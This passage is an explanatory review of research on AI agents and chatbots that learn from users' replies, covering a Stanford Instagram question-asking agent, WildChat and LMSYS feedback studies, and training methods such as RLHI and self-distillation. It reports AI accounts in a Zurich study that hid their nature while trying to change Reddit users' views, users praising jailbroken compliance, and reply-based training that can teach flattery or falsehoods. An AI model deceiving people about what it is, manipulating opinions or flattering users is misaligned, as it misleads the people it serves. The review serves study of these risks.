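The researchers retrained the vision model on new answers as they came in. Once the model had seen enough deer, its uncertainty about them fell, and the agent received more reward for asking about something else.

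### Four agents compared

Krishna and colleagues also ran three control agents. One had only the knowledge reward, which made it an active learner. Another had only the interaction reward, so it was trained to get answers of any kind. The third, the baseline, had both rewards and a further one for grammatical language. It could compose questions freely instead of choosing from the compressed set.

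| Agent | Share of questions answered at the end | Accuracy of the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 33%, up from 22% | 39.44% |
| Knowledge-only | 12.3% | 31.4%, and levelling off |
| Answer-seeking | Highest of the four | Little improvement |
| Baseline | 6%, when the researchers halted it | Little improvement |

The accuracy figures come from a separate test of 50,104 questions about social media photos, with answers collected from crowdworkers. Sarcastic or false replies on Instagram therefore couldn't raise the score.

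The knowledge-only agent asked longer and harder questions over time, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people. It posted 274,893 questions and got about 30,000 answers, while the full agent got about 70,000 answers from fewer questions. For the same number of answers, the two agents' vision models improved by about the same amount, so the full agent's advantage was that more people answered it, not that their answers were more informative.

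The answer-seeking agent, whose only goal was to get replies, settled on a small set of easy questions, such as what time of day someone took a photo or what colour a shirt was. People were happy to answer these, and the agent had the highest response rate of the four. But the vision model trained on their answers began to produce little except times and colours.

The baseline failed for a different reason. Its questions became incoherent, so fewer people answered, which left it with less evidence about what makes a good question. Rewarding an agent for both answers and knowledge was therefore not enough, at least with so few exchanges to learn from.

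The full agent's questions also became easier. Krishna and colleagues sorted them into 21 categories. By the end of the experiment, the agent was asking more about materials, colours and whether something was present ("Is that a bear?"), and less about numbers, actions and reasons ("Why is the man wearing gloves?"). The researchers interpret this as the agent learning the community's norms, since people online prefer requests that take little effort. An agent like this will therefore tend to have gaps in its knowledge wherever people find the questions tiresome.

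Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) gives an example of how a question's wording can affect the reply. If an agent asks what type of animal is in a photo of a person with a deer, a user might reply sarcastically, "That's a human." If the agent asks whether the animal is a dog, the user is more likely to correct it. Such a guess can suggest a wrong answer to a user who is unsure, but the risk is lower when the user took the photo.

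To see how much better the wording could get, Krishna and colleagues hired people to edit the agent's questions while keeping their meaning. The edited questions got usable answers 37% of the time, only 4 points more than the full agent's. Many of the people who didn't answer may have missed the comment or may never reply to strangers, whatever the question. Counting every silence as a failure can therefore mislabel a good question, but over hundreds of thousands of questions the classifier could still learn which kinds did better.

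The vision model also learned more from the Instagram answers than from existing sets of labelled images. With equal numbers of examples, accuracy rose from 18.13% to 39.44% with the Instagram data and from 11.24% to 17.45% with the older data. The test favoured the Instagram data because the test photos also came from social media. Still, developers who want a model to work in a particular place have good reason to collect data there. In his 2021 dissertation, *Visual intelligence through human learning*, Krishna describes the gain as hundreds of new concepts.

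Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In one sentence, Krishna and colleagues attribute the 6% to the knowledge-only agent and the 12.3% to the baseline, but in later passages they reverse the two, as in the table above. Even with the later attribution, 30,000 answers to 274,893 questions is an average of 10.9%, which is too low for a rate that fell steadily to 12.3%, unless they rounded the number of answers down. They also report that the agent's performance improved by 112%, but a rise from 18.13% to 39.44% is about 118%. None of this changes the ranking of the agents.

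### Disclosure and consent

Every question began with the words "We are a computer science research project", and the account's profile carried the same message. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk reviewed each question alongside its photo, and the agent posted only the questions they approved as inoffensive. According to the slides, the agent commented only on public posts with common hashtags that encourage engagement. Stanford's ethics board approved the study.

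Forty-eight hours after each question, the researchers sent the person a private message, whether or not they had replied. It explained that answers would help improve an AI agent's ability to recognise things in images, and that people could ask the researchers not to use theirs. But nobody had agreed to take part beforehand. The introduction also didn't mention AI, and "we" could have made some people think a researcher had written the question.

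The message promised not to release anyone's original photo or answer publicly. The article is unclear about what the researchers did release. They report that they deposited anonymised images and text in a public repository, but also that they could not release users' images.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether the agent got responses more or less often when it identified itself as an AI, and found no statistical difference. They conclude that neither novelty nor a wish to help a research project explained why people answered. The result is encouraging for developers who worry that people will answer less if an agent says it is an AI, although such a test can miss a small effect. People might also care more about who is asking when the question is about their health or money.

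A later experiment on Reddit shows how much worse people can react when they don't know they are dealing with AI. University of Zurich researchers had AI accounts argue with people in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. They received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change or significantly challenge their view.

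The Zurich researchers also had approval from an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by the approval but the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit said it was preparing formal legal demands, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Neither study got people's consent in advance. However, the Zurich accounts hid what they were and tried to change people's opinions, while the Instagram agent introduced itself as research and asked about things like birds and cakes.

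### How much applies to chatbots

The Instagram experiment is unusually good evidence that an agent can learn from ordinary replies, because it involved real people who were free to ignore the agent. Comparisons with the control agents also show what each reward contributed. Krishna and colleagues report only one deployment of each agent, so luck may have played some part, but the differences between the agents are large.

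The setting was much easier than a public chatbot's, though. People usually know what is in their own photos, and they had little to gain by lying about it. Stanford HAI notes that the agent also chose whom to approach, so a group of users couldn't organise an attack on it. A chatbot that anyone can message lacks this protection. Even on Instagram, the agent could have learned biases from the people who answered.

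A reward for getting replies might favour rude or provocative questions, since these can also make people respond. Crowdworkers removed any such questions before people on Instagram could see them, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have stayed polite without supervision. The agent also learned from single exchanges with very many people, so the results don't show how quickly someone would tire of an agent that kept asking, or whether it could learn one person's preferences.

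The agent also made poor use of corrections. In an example from Krishna's slides, it asks what the cat in a photo is doing, and the owner replies, "You mean the goat? It is trying to climb a tree." The reply answers the question and shows that the agent mistook a goat for a cat. Krishna lists the failure to use such corrections as a limitation, along with the lack of longer conversations. A chatbot that learns from replies would need to use corrections and hold longer conversations, since users often explain what went wrong over several messages.

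The vision model was also far weaker than those of 2026. Krishna notes that it was small and that the project began before foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. A current model could probably name most of the birds and desserts without asking, so it would gain much less from these questions. It would gain more from asking about things a photo doesn't show. For example, when the agent asked whether a plane was commercial, the owner added that it was flying from Amsterdam to Saint Martin.

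No later field experiment on a similar scale seems to have had an agent learn from strangers' replies what to ask. The 2024 survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* found that language-model agents mostly learned from others by updating a memory, and that few researchers had updated the models' weights. *SCOOP* (2025) proposes another agent that learns by asking questions in natural language, but it gets its answers from an oracle.

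## What people's replies to chatbots contain

The Instagram agent chose whom to ask and what to ask them. Chatbot users start the conversation and usually want something from it, so their replies contain feedback that nobody requested. Researchers can use logs of these conversations to measure how often people react to a response and how they react. They can't tell from the logs whether a user who objected was right, and the logs contain no reaction from users who read a response and leave.

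### Two public collections

Companies seldom publish their logs, so most research relies on two collections that academics gathered by offering free access to chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. About 41% of the conversations had more than one exchange. In a sample of 1,000, 62% of opening requests were for creative writing or similar help, and 7% were for coding.

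Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations that visitors to their website had with 25 models between April and August 2023. The site ranks models, and visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. The most common topics were coding and software. Liu and colleagues describe these visitors as people testing models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that their adversarial and explicit requests tend to come early in a conversation. But nearly half the conversations were with the site's default model, so many visitors may have simply used the model they were given rather than come to test. Zheng and colleagues also found batches of near-identical requests that scripts may have submitted.

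The people who used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ from a company's ordinary customers. They paid nothing, needed no account, and agreed to let strangers read what they wrote, which gave anyone with confidential work good reason to stay away. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the site hosting WildChat's chatbot drew mostly people who work in IT, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make elsewhere. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user messages in WildChat and 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

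The two groups also differ from each other. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a classifier given only the users' words correctly identified which of two public collections a conversation came from 63% to 87% of the time, depending on the pair. *WildVis* (2024) gives examples such as requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A figure from one collection may therefore not hold for the other, let alone for paying customers.

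Newer logs are less clean. The extended version of WildChat runs to July 2025 and has huge spikes in traffic towards the end. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that wasn't conversation. Much of what researchers know about replies therefore comes from people using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) counts part of a user's message as feedback if it refers to the model's last response, and sorts feedback into five types. In the made-up examples below, a user asked for a chart of sales by region and got a map.

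| Type of feedback | Example | Cases in the hand-labelled sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I need a chart that compares the regions' sales" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted bars" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are these figures for the whole year?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

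Clarification here means that the user asks for something they expected the response to contain. The clarifying questions in earlier sections come from the agent. Users who rephrase a request write as though they were starting the conversation again, so a detector can recognise rephrasing only by comparing the new message with the earlier request.

The counts come from the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one exchange. One of the researchers removed the offensive and non-English ones, leaving 223, and found feedback in 77 (35%). About a third of all conversations in the collection have a second exchange, so if the sample is typical, about 12% of all its conversations contain feedback.

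### How often people react

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat. The last column of the table leaves out opening requests, since users have no response to react to yet.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% | – |
| New request | 40.40% | 55% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 7% |
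| Praise | 1.25% | 2% |

After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of messages. By then, most people who got what they wanted have left, and so have most who gave up. The category also includes refining a request or adding detail, so a novelist who asks for changes to one scene after another would be recorded as making a long run of re-attempts. The high share therefore doesn't show that long conversations go badly. Re-attempts with feedback averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

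Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of later turns. In the WildChat part of their sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. These rates are far higher than Jin and colleagues', partly because Jin and colleagues count a substantially reworded request as a new request, while Liu and colleagues would usually count it as feedback. Liu and colleagues' sample is also small and includes some very long conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in all the LMSYS conversations in the sample, so these can't show how common feedback is in LMSYS as a whole.

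Researchers agree that criticism is more common than praise, but their estimates of the ratio differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic method found about 15 negative cases for every positive one across LMSYS-Chat-1M, and Jin and colleagues' figures imply about 25 re-attempts for each message of praise. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4's labels for 88,920 WildChat conversations, of which 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, a ratio of only 2.4 to 1. GPT-4 had learned signs of satisfaction from conversations with thumbs ratings, so it may have recognised satisfied users who never said thank you. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a model helps users get what they want, while thanking it has little practical benefit. A lack of praise is therefore weak evidence that users are unhappy.

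### Finding feedback automatically

Nobody can read a million conversations, so the larger counts depend on language models to find the feedback. To judge how well a model does this, researchers compare its labels with people's, and they first need to know how far people agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

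Suppose two people each mark 60% of messages as feedback. If they chose the messages at random, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of messages. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.7. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Two members of Liu and colleagues' team labeled messages with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which type it was. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback. So careful readers disagree about a fair number of messages. In one conversation, a user said they would like to know how the model worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector marked this as asking for clarification. The human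 annotator had treated it as a new request, but the researchers acknowledge that the first answer could have been missing something.

On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini was right about whether a message contained feedback only 41.6% of the time. Marking every message as feedback would have been right 67% of the time. The model's recall, the share of real feedback that it found, was 35.9%, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would find about 36, miss 64 and raise 23 false alarms. It did much better, with 81.1% accuracy, on short excerpts containing just one reply to judge. (Its accuracy on the fully labelled set was higher, at 55.4%, when it also had to separate praise from criticism. That should be impossible if the two tests counted messages in the same way, so these figures are best treated as rough.)

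GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones are probably better at detecting feedback. But recent papers that use newer models don't report those models' accuracy on the same conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses Qwen3-30B to sort users' next messages into four outcomes. One person checked a sample of positive cases, which can reveal false alarms but not missed feedback.

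In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to label conversations that had gone wrong. The two models' agreement (kappa) was 0.62 when they read the conversations themselves, and 0.84 when they read only a short report listing tags, such as one for a frustrated user. But sharing the same short report left the models less to disagree about, and two models can agree on a wrong label.

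Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IEvoAgent*, found that the kind of feedback people give depends on the kind of response they received, so a detector might improve by considering the response as well as the reply. Some feedback will remain hard to notice because the user doesn't present it as feedback. For example, someone might ask for a chart that will print well in black and white, then ask for each region to have its own colour. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on messages that conflicted with an earlier request in this way. Without an instruction to look for conflicts, the models recognised them 19.79% of the time on average and mostly followed the latest message.

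### What people praise

Users sometimes praise responses that a developer wouldn't want to encourage. From each collection, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 at random, and scored them for toxicity with an automatic tool. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing.

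In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the requests that led to praise were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The users who sent them praised the model to encourage it to go further, so their praise is poor evidence that the last response was good. In WildChat, by contrast, requests that led to praise scored highest on a measure of quality that includes how specific and complex a request is. Some of those users may have been pleased with a good answer to a hard question.

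The difference in toxicity was small, and the labels behind it were unreliable. In the hand-labelled conversations, only about a quarter of the messages that GPT-4o-mini labelled as praise were praise. If the mislabelled messages were otherwise ordinary, they would have made the difference look smaller, and requests that lead to real praise would be more toxic than the scores suggest.

A few users can also account for a large share of such messages. The most common jailbreaking prompt that Zhao and colleagues tracked, which asks for sexually explicit stories, appeared 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. That is an average of about 18 times each, so a system that learns from every message would give these users far more weight than someone who visits once.

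Refusals explain little of the criticism in users' replies. Liu and colleagues found that models refused in fewer than 3% of cases in every group, and about as often before praise as before criticism.

### When people say nothing

A user who leaves after one response may be satisfied or may have given up. A change of subject doesn't show what the user thought of the response either. One WildChat user, for example, asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asked for some web code in the next message. An earlier classification included a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because nobody can identify these cases without knowing that the response was wrong.

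In studies that identified chatbots' errors, users often did not react to them. In 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' 2019 self-feeding chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of feedback. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it judged that something had gone wrong in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

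By this count, about 87,000 conversations contained no overt sign of a problem, but 57% of those had gone wrong. A developer who took silence for satisfaction would have been mistaken more often than not. However, 63% of the conversations ended after a single response, so the users had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Opus 4.6 also had to judge what counted as a failure and could not ask the user, who might have been content.

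A user's silence is better evidence of an acceptable answer when the model fails less often. Potts and Sudhof had four recent models answer 2,000 of the single-response requests again, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. If all those users had stayed silent, over 90% of the silences would have followed an acceptable answer. Potts and Sudhof also report that most of the remaining failures are still invisible, but the new responses were never shown to users, so nobody could have complained about them.

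Users who write nothing may still reveal their preferences through mouse movements and gaze. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both from 59 paid online workers, using webcams to track gaze. When they added these data to a text-only reward model, its accuracy at predicting which responses people preferred rose from 55% to 64%. This is a useful gain, but the predictions are still far from reliable, and many customers would object to a chatbot that tracked their gaze.

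### Feedback for everyone and feedback for one user

Feedback may apply only to the person who gave it, even when a detector finds and classifies it correctly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

Gemini 3 Flash classified 47.9% of the negative feedback as containing something a model could act on for every future user who asked the same question. The rest was either personal to the user, like the vegan request, or gave a model nothing to act on, as "That's wrong" often does. A person who reviewed 165 of the classifications judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to judge the others. The reviewer could see Gemini's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree.

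Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. By this estimate, 36% preferred concise answers, 50% preferred long, informative ones, and the rest had no clear preference. If a developer responded to "make it shorter" by shortening answers for everyone, the change would displease more users than it pleased. Users agreed more about tone, with 85% preferring a serious one and 5% a casual one.

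Feedback that would apply to everyone can still be false, and a conversation log doesn't include correct answers to check it against. The false reply "No, Switzerland uses the euro" would count as pointing out an error with a correction, because it has the same form as a true correction.

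## Training models on logged replies

Conversation logs show what users object to, but not whether learning from those objections improves a model. To test this, researchers train a model on logged conversations and then give it new requests. They have tried four ways of training on a user's reply: using only whether it was praise or criticism, rewriting the model's response to meet the complaint, scoring new answers against a summary of the user's past conversations, and measuring how the reply changes the model's predictions.

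### Using only praise and criticism

The simplest method uses only whether a user's reply was positive or negative. A language model labels the replies, and training then makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this in 2024 with KTO, a training method that needs each response marked only as good or bad, with no second response for comparison.

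Liu and colleagues repeated the approach on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral. They tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, and on WildBench, a set of longer and more detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 out of 10 after training on the LMSYS logs and rose to 6.15 with WildChat. Its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral started from much lower scores and improved on MT-Bench with both sets of logs, but on WildBench it improved substantially only with WildChat.

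Training on the polarity of a user's feedback treats the whole response as good or bad. If a user asks for a label on the y-axis, this method makes the whole chart less likely, including the colours and scale, which were fine. It also makes harmful responses more likely, since users often praise a model for complying with inappropriate requests.

Another problem is that the quality of a praised response is limited by the ability of the model that wrote it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate logged responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. The usual figure corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.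 It was trained on all the responses, not only the praised ones, but the result shows how much a newer model can lose by imitating an older one.

### Rewriting the response

Jin and colleagues turn complaints into preference pairs, with the revised response preferred to the original. This is the first of two methods they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI).

The training also takes account of who was asking. A language model reads each user's past conversations and writes a short summary of their preferences, called a persona. For a conversation x, a persona p and a response y, let

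s(y) = log [π(y | x, p) / π₀(y | x, p)]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The score s is zero at first and rises as the response becomes more likely than it was. If y⁺ is the revision and y⁻ the original, training maximises the average over all pairs of

log σ(β · [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given difference in scores counts. In words, training makes the revision more likely relative to the original than it was at the start, for a user with this persona.

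Suppose training doubles the probability of the labelled chart and halves that of the unlabelled one. The scores then differ by log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 1, σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With β at 0.1, it rises only to 0.53, so training has to move the model much further from its starting point to reach 0.8.

Jin and colleagues took users' messages from WildChat but replaced the GPT responses with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training. The users' complaints are therefore about responses that are no longer in the training data. Llama generated its responses with the surrounding conversation as context, so it may have repeated some of the faults. But a user who objected to a missing label in ChatGPT's chart might not have objected to Llama's chart.

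OpenAI's o3 read the earlier conversations of 100 WildChat users, then compared the model's responses to their later messages with ChatGPT's original responses. Training raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. The win rate still reached 46.3% when the model wrote its new responses for training without seeing the complaint or the original response, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had written. Ten recruited people preferred the trained model's responses to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time, though they were judging other people's conversations.

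Complaints made even less difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the requests don't come from a known user. Llama's win rate rose from 20.9% to 35.2% with the complaints and to 34.7% without them.

RLHI also depends heavily on filtering by a reward model. Without this filtering, the win rate on WildChat users' conversations rose by only 2.5 points. Reward models usually learn from ratings or comparisons, so RLHI still relies on the kind of data that replies were supposed to replace. The variety of users also mattered, as the model learned more from conversations with 1,268 people than from a similar amount with ten.

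Jin and colleagues also used rewriting to improve reasoning, but with simulated corrections. They started with 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, and human annotators had already marked the faulty steps in each solution. A simulated user then wrote something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. After training, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, and the gains extended to science questions. These benchmarks have known answers, so the result doesn't depend on grading by another model. But the simulated users objected only to wrong solutions, while real users sometimes object to correct ones.

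Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of complaints helps. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new answers to requests where users had criticized the original response. They gave it either the request alone or the request with the original response and the complaint. They then trained Vicuna and Mistral to imitate its answers.

| Model and logs | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
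|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

On MT-Bench, including the complaint helped in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the other. On WildBench, it hurt in every case, and Vicuna ended up below the 26.0 it had scored before training. Mistral still finished far above its starting score of −19.0, but it improved more by imitating answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without the complaint.

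Liu and colleagues suggest that the targeted examples may help only with easier tasks. They also point out that WildBench requests are usually specific, so training a model to guess unstated wishes could make it follow stated ones less closely. That seems plausible, especially because many complaints are personal, like the request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

### Scoring answers against a persona

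No complaint follows many of the requests in the logs. Jin and colleagues' other method can still use these requests if the user has a history. The model generates 64 responses to each request, and a reward model scores them based on the user's persona. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected one. If a user has often asked for figures and evidence, the reward model should give higher scores to answers that include them.

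This method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 20.9% to 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the highest figure Jin and colleagues report. But the same training reached 77.0% without personas in the reward model's input. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from training against a good reward model, and very little from what users had revealed about themselves.

The personas had a larger effect on conversations with a known user. In the test on WildChat users, they raised the win rate for personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0%. However, the judge, o3, wrote its own summary of each user's history before judging personalisation. If language models tend to misread the same users in the same way, the same errors could affect both the training and the judging.

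### Comparing predictions before and after the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues need neither a rewritten response nor a reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often tell what was wrong with a response once it has read the user's reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The researchers calculate these probabilities for the logged response twice, first from the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added to the prompt as guidance. For each token in the response, they calculate

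A = log [π(token | context, reply) / π(token | context)]

where the context includes the earlier tokens of the response. If the reply makes a token less likely, A is negative and training lowers the token's probability. If the reply makes it more likely, A is positive and training raises it.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes but adds a few more words, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the first unwanted token had a probability of 0.30 before the reply and 0.02 after it. Then A = log(0.02/0.30), or about −2.7. If the only alternative was to stop after YES, the probability of stopping rose from 0.70 to 0.98, so its A would be about +0.3. The user objected only to the extra words, so the probability of YES should barely change and its A should be close to zero. Polarity training would have suppressed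 the correct answer along with the extra words.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns to make the same predictions without the user's reply that it would make with it. The calculation is exact only if the model being trained wrote the responses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote WildChat's responses, so the calculation is only approximate when other models are trained on them.

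An unrelated reply from the user has little effect. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", A was close to zero for every token. This is useful because many follow-up messages are new requests. The method sometimes gave slightly positive values after a change of subject, which is a mistake if the user moved on because the response was bad.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of conversations picked at random.

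| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, random conversations | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B, selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
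| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every benchmark. Its gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 is equivalent to winning about 21 more of the 805 comparisons. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval 2.0 but got worse at maths and coding. With random conversations, the improvements were smaller, and Qwen3-8B also got worse at maths and coding.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with their own in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* and found less benefit. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered that of Ministral 3 14B, another open model, from 49.8 to 48.7.

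### What this training maximises

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an argument that their method maximises the user's latent reward, meaning how much the user values the response. Let r be the value to the user of a response followed by a particular reply. The argument assumes that users tend to send the replies they value most:

p(reply | context, response) ∝ p(reply | context) · exp(r)

It also assumes that the model uses the reply as Bayes' rule would:

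π(response | context, reply) ∝ π(response | context) · p(reply | context, response)

Finally, the value R of a response is the average of r over the replies it receives. With A calculated for the whole response, its average over those replies is then

R − log Z

where Z is the average of exp(r) over the replies people would send in this context whatever the response. Kleine Buening and colleagues call these assumptions idealised, and the conclusion has two further problems.

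One problem is that Z depends on the response. Suppose every reply to a good chart is worth 5 to the user and every reply to a bad chart is worth 1. Then log Z is also 5 for the good chart and 1 for the bad one, so both charts score zero. Maximising the formula is the same as maximising what the user values only if Z is the same for every response.

The other problem is that Bayes' rule gives the wrong result for complaints. People send replies like "I said YES or NO only" after wordy answers, so a model that applied the rule literally would assign a higher probability to a wordy answer after seeing that reply, and training would reinforce it. The method works because the model is prompted to use the reply as a guide to a better answer. Its success therefore depends on how well the model interprets complaints, which the derivation can't guarantee.

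Even if the argument held, it would be about what this user wants, which may not be true or good for them. Suppose a model gives "franc" a probability of 0.95 as Switzerland's currency, and a user insists that it's the euro. If the user's claim lowers the probability to 0.40, A is about −0.9 and training teaches the model a falsehood. If the probability falls only to 0.94, A is about −0.01 and almost nothing changes. So the model's own judgement has to protect it against mistaken users, and that judgement varied widely between models in Ma and colleagues' tests.

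Training on replies can similarly teach a model to flatter. If someone shares a poem and answers the model's criticism with "You could be nicer about it", training makes the critical words less probable, and later poets get kinder but less useful reviews. The method uses the reply as evidence rather than as the reward, but a reply from someone who wants flattery still pushes the model towards it. Training can also reduce flattery when users dislike it, as one of the researchers' simulated users disliked stock praise such as "Good question."

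Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest including principles for interpreting feedback in the prompt, but don't report testing this.

### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues concluded from their mixed results that users' replies are a noisy learning signal. Before any training, they had also used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's answers on the LMSYS conversations. Given only the original request, the reward model rated the answer that used the complaint higher 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48% of the time.

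In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that the problem lies largely with the judges. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise responses with and without seeing the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision fixed the issue. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions and chose the better one.

The experiment used 1,000 real complaints and 2,000 responses with planted errors. To plant each error, a model made one small change to a good answer, such as naming the wrong software library, and wrote a matching complaint. The last row of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint passed the check and the other revision failed.

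| | Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without the complaint | 86% | 49% | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed with the complaint | 96% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the only revision that fixed the issue | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

The results from the planted errors are good evidence that accurate complaints help and that LLM judges can miss the benefit. A complaint that only said the answer was wrong helped about a third as much as one that explained the fix. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge failed to prefer the corrected answer in 45% of the cases where only one answer was correct.

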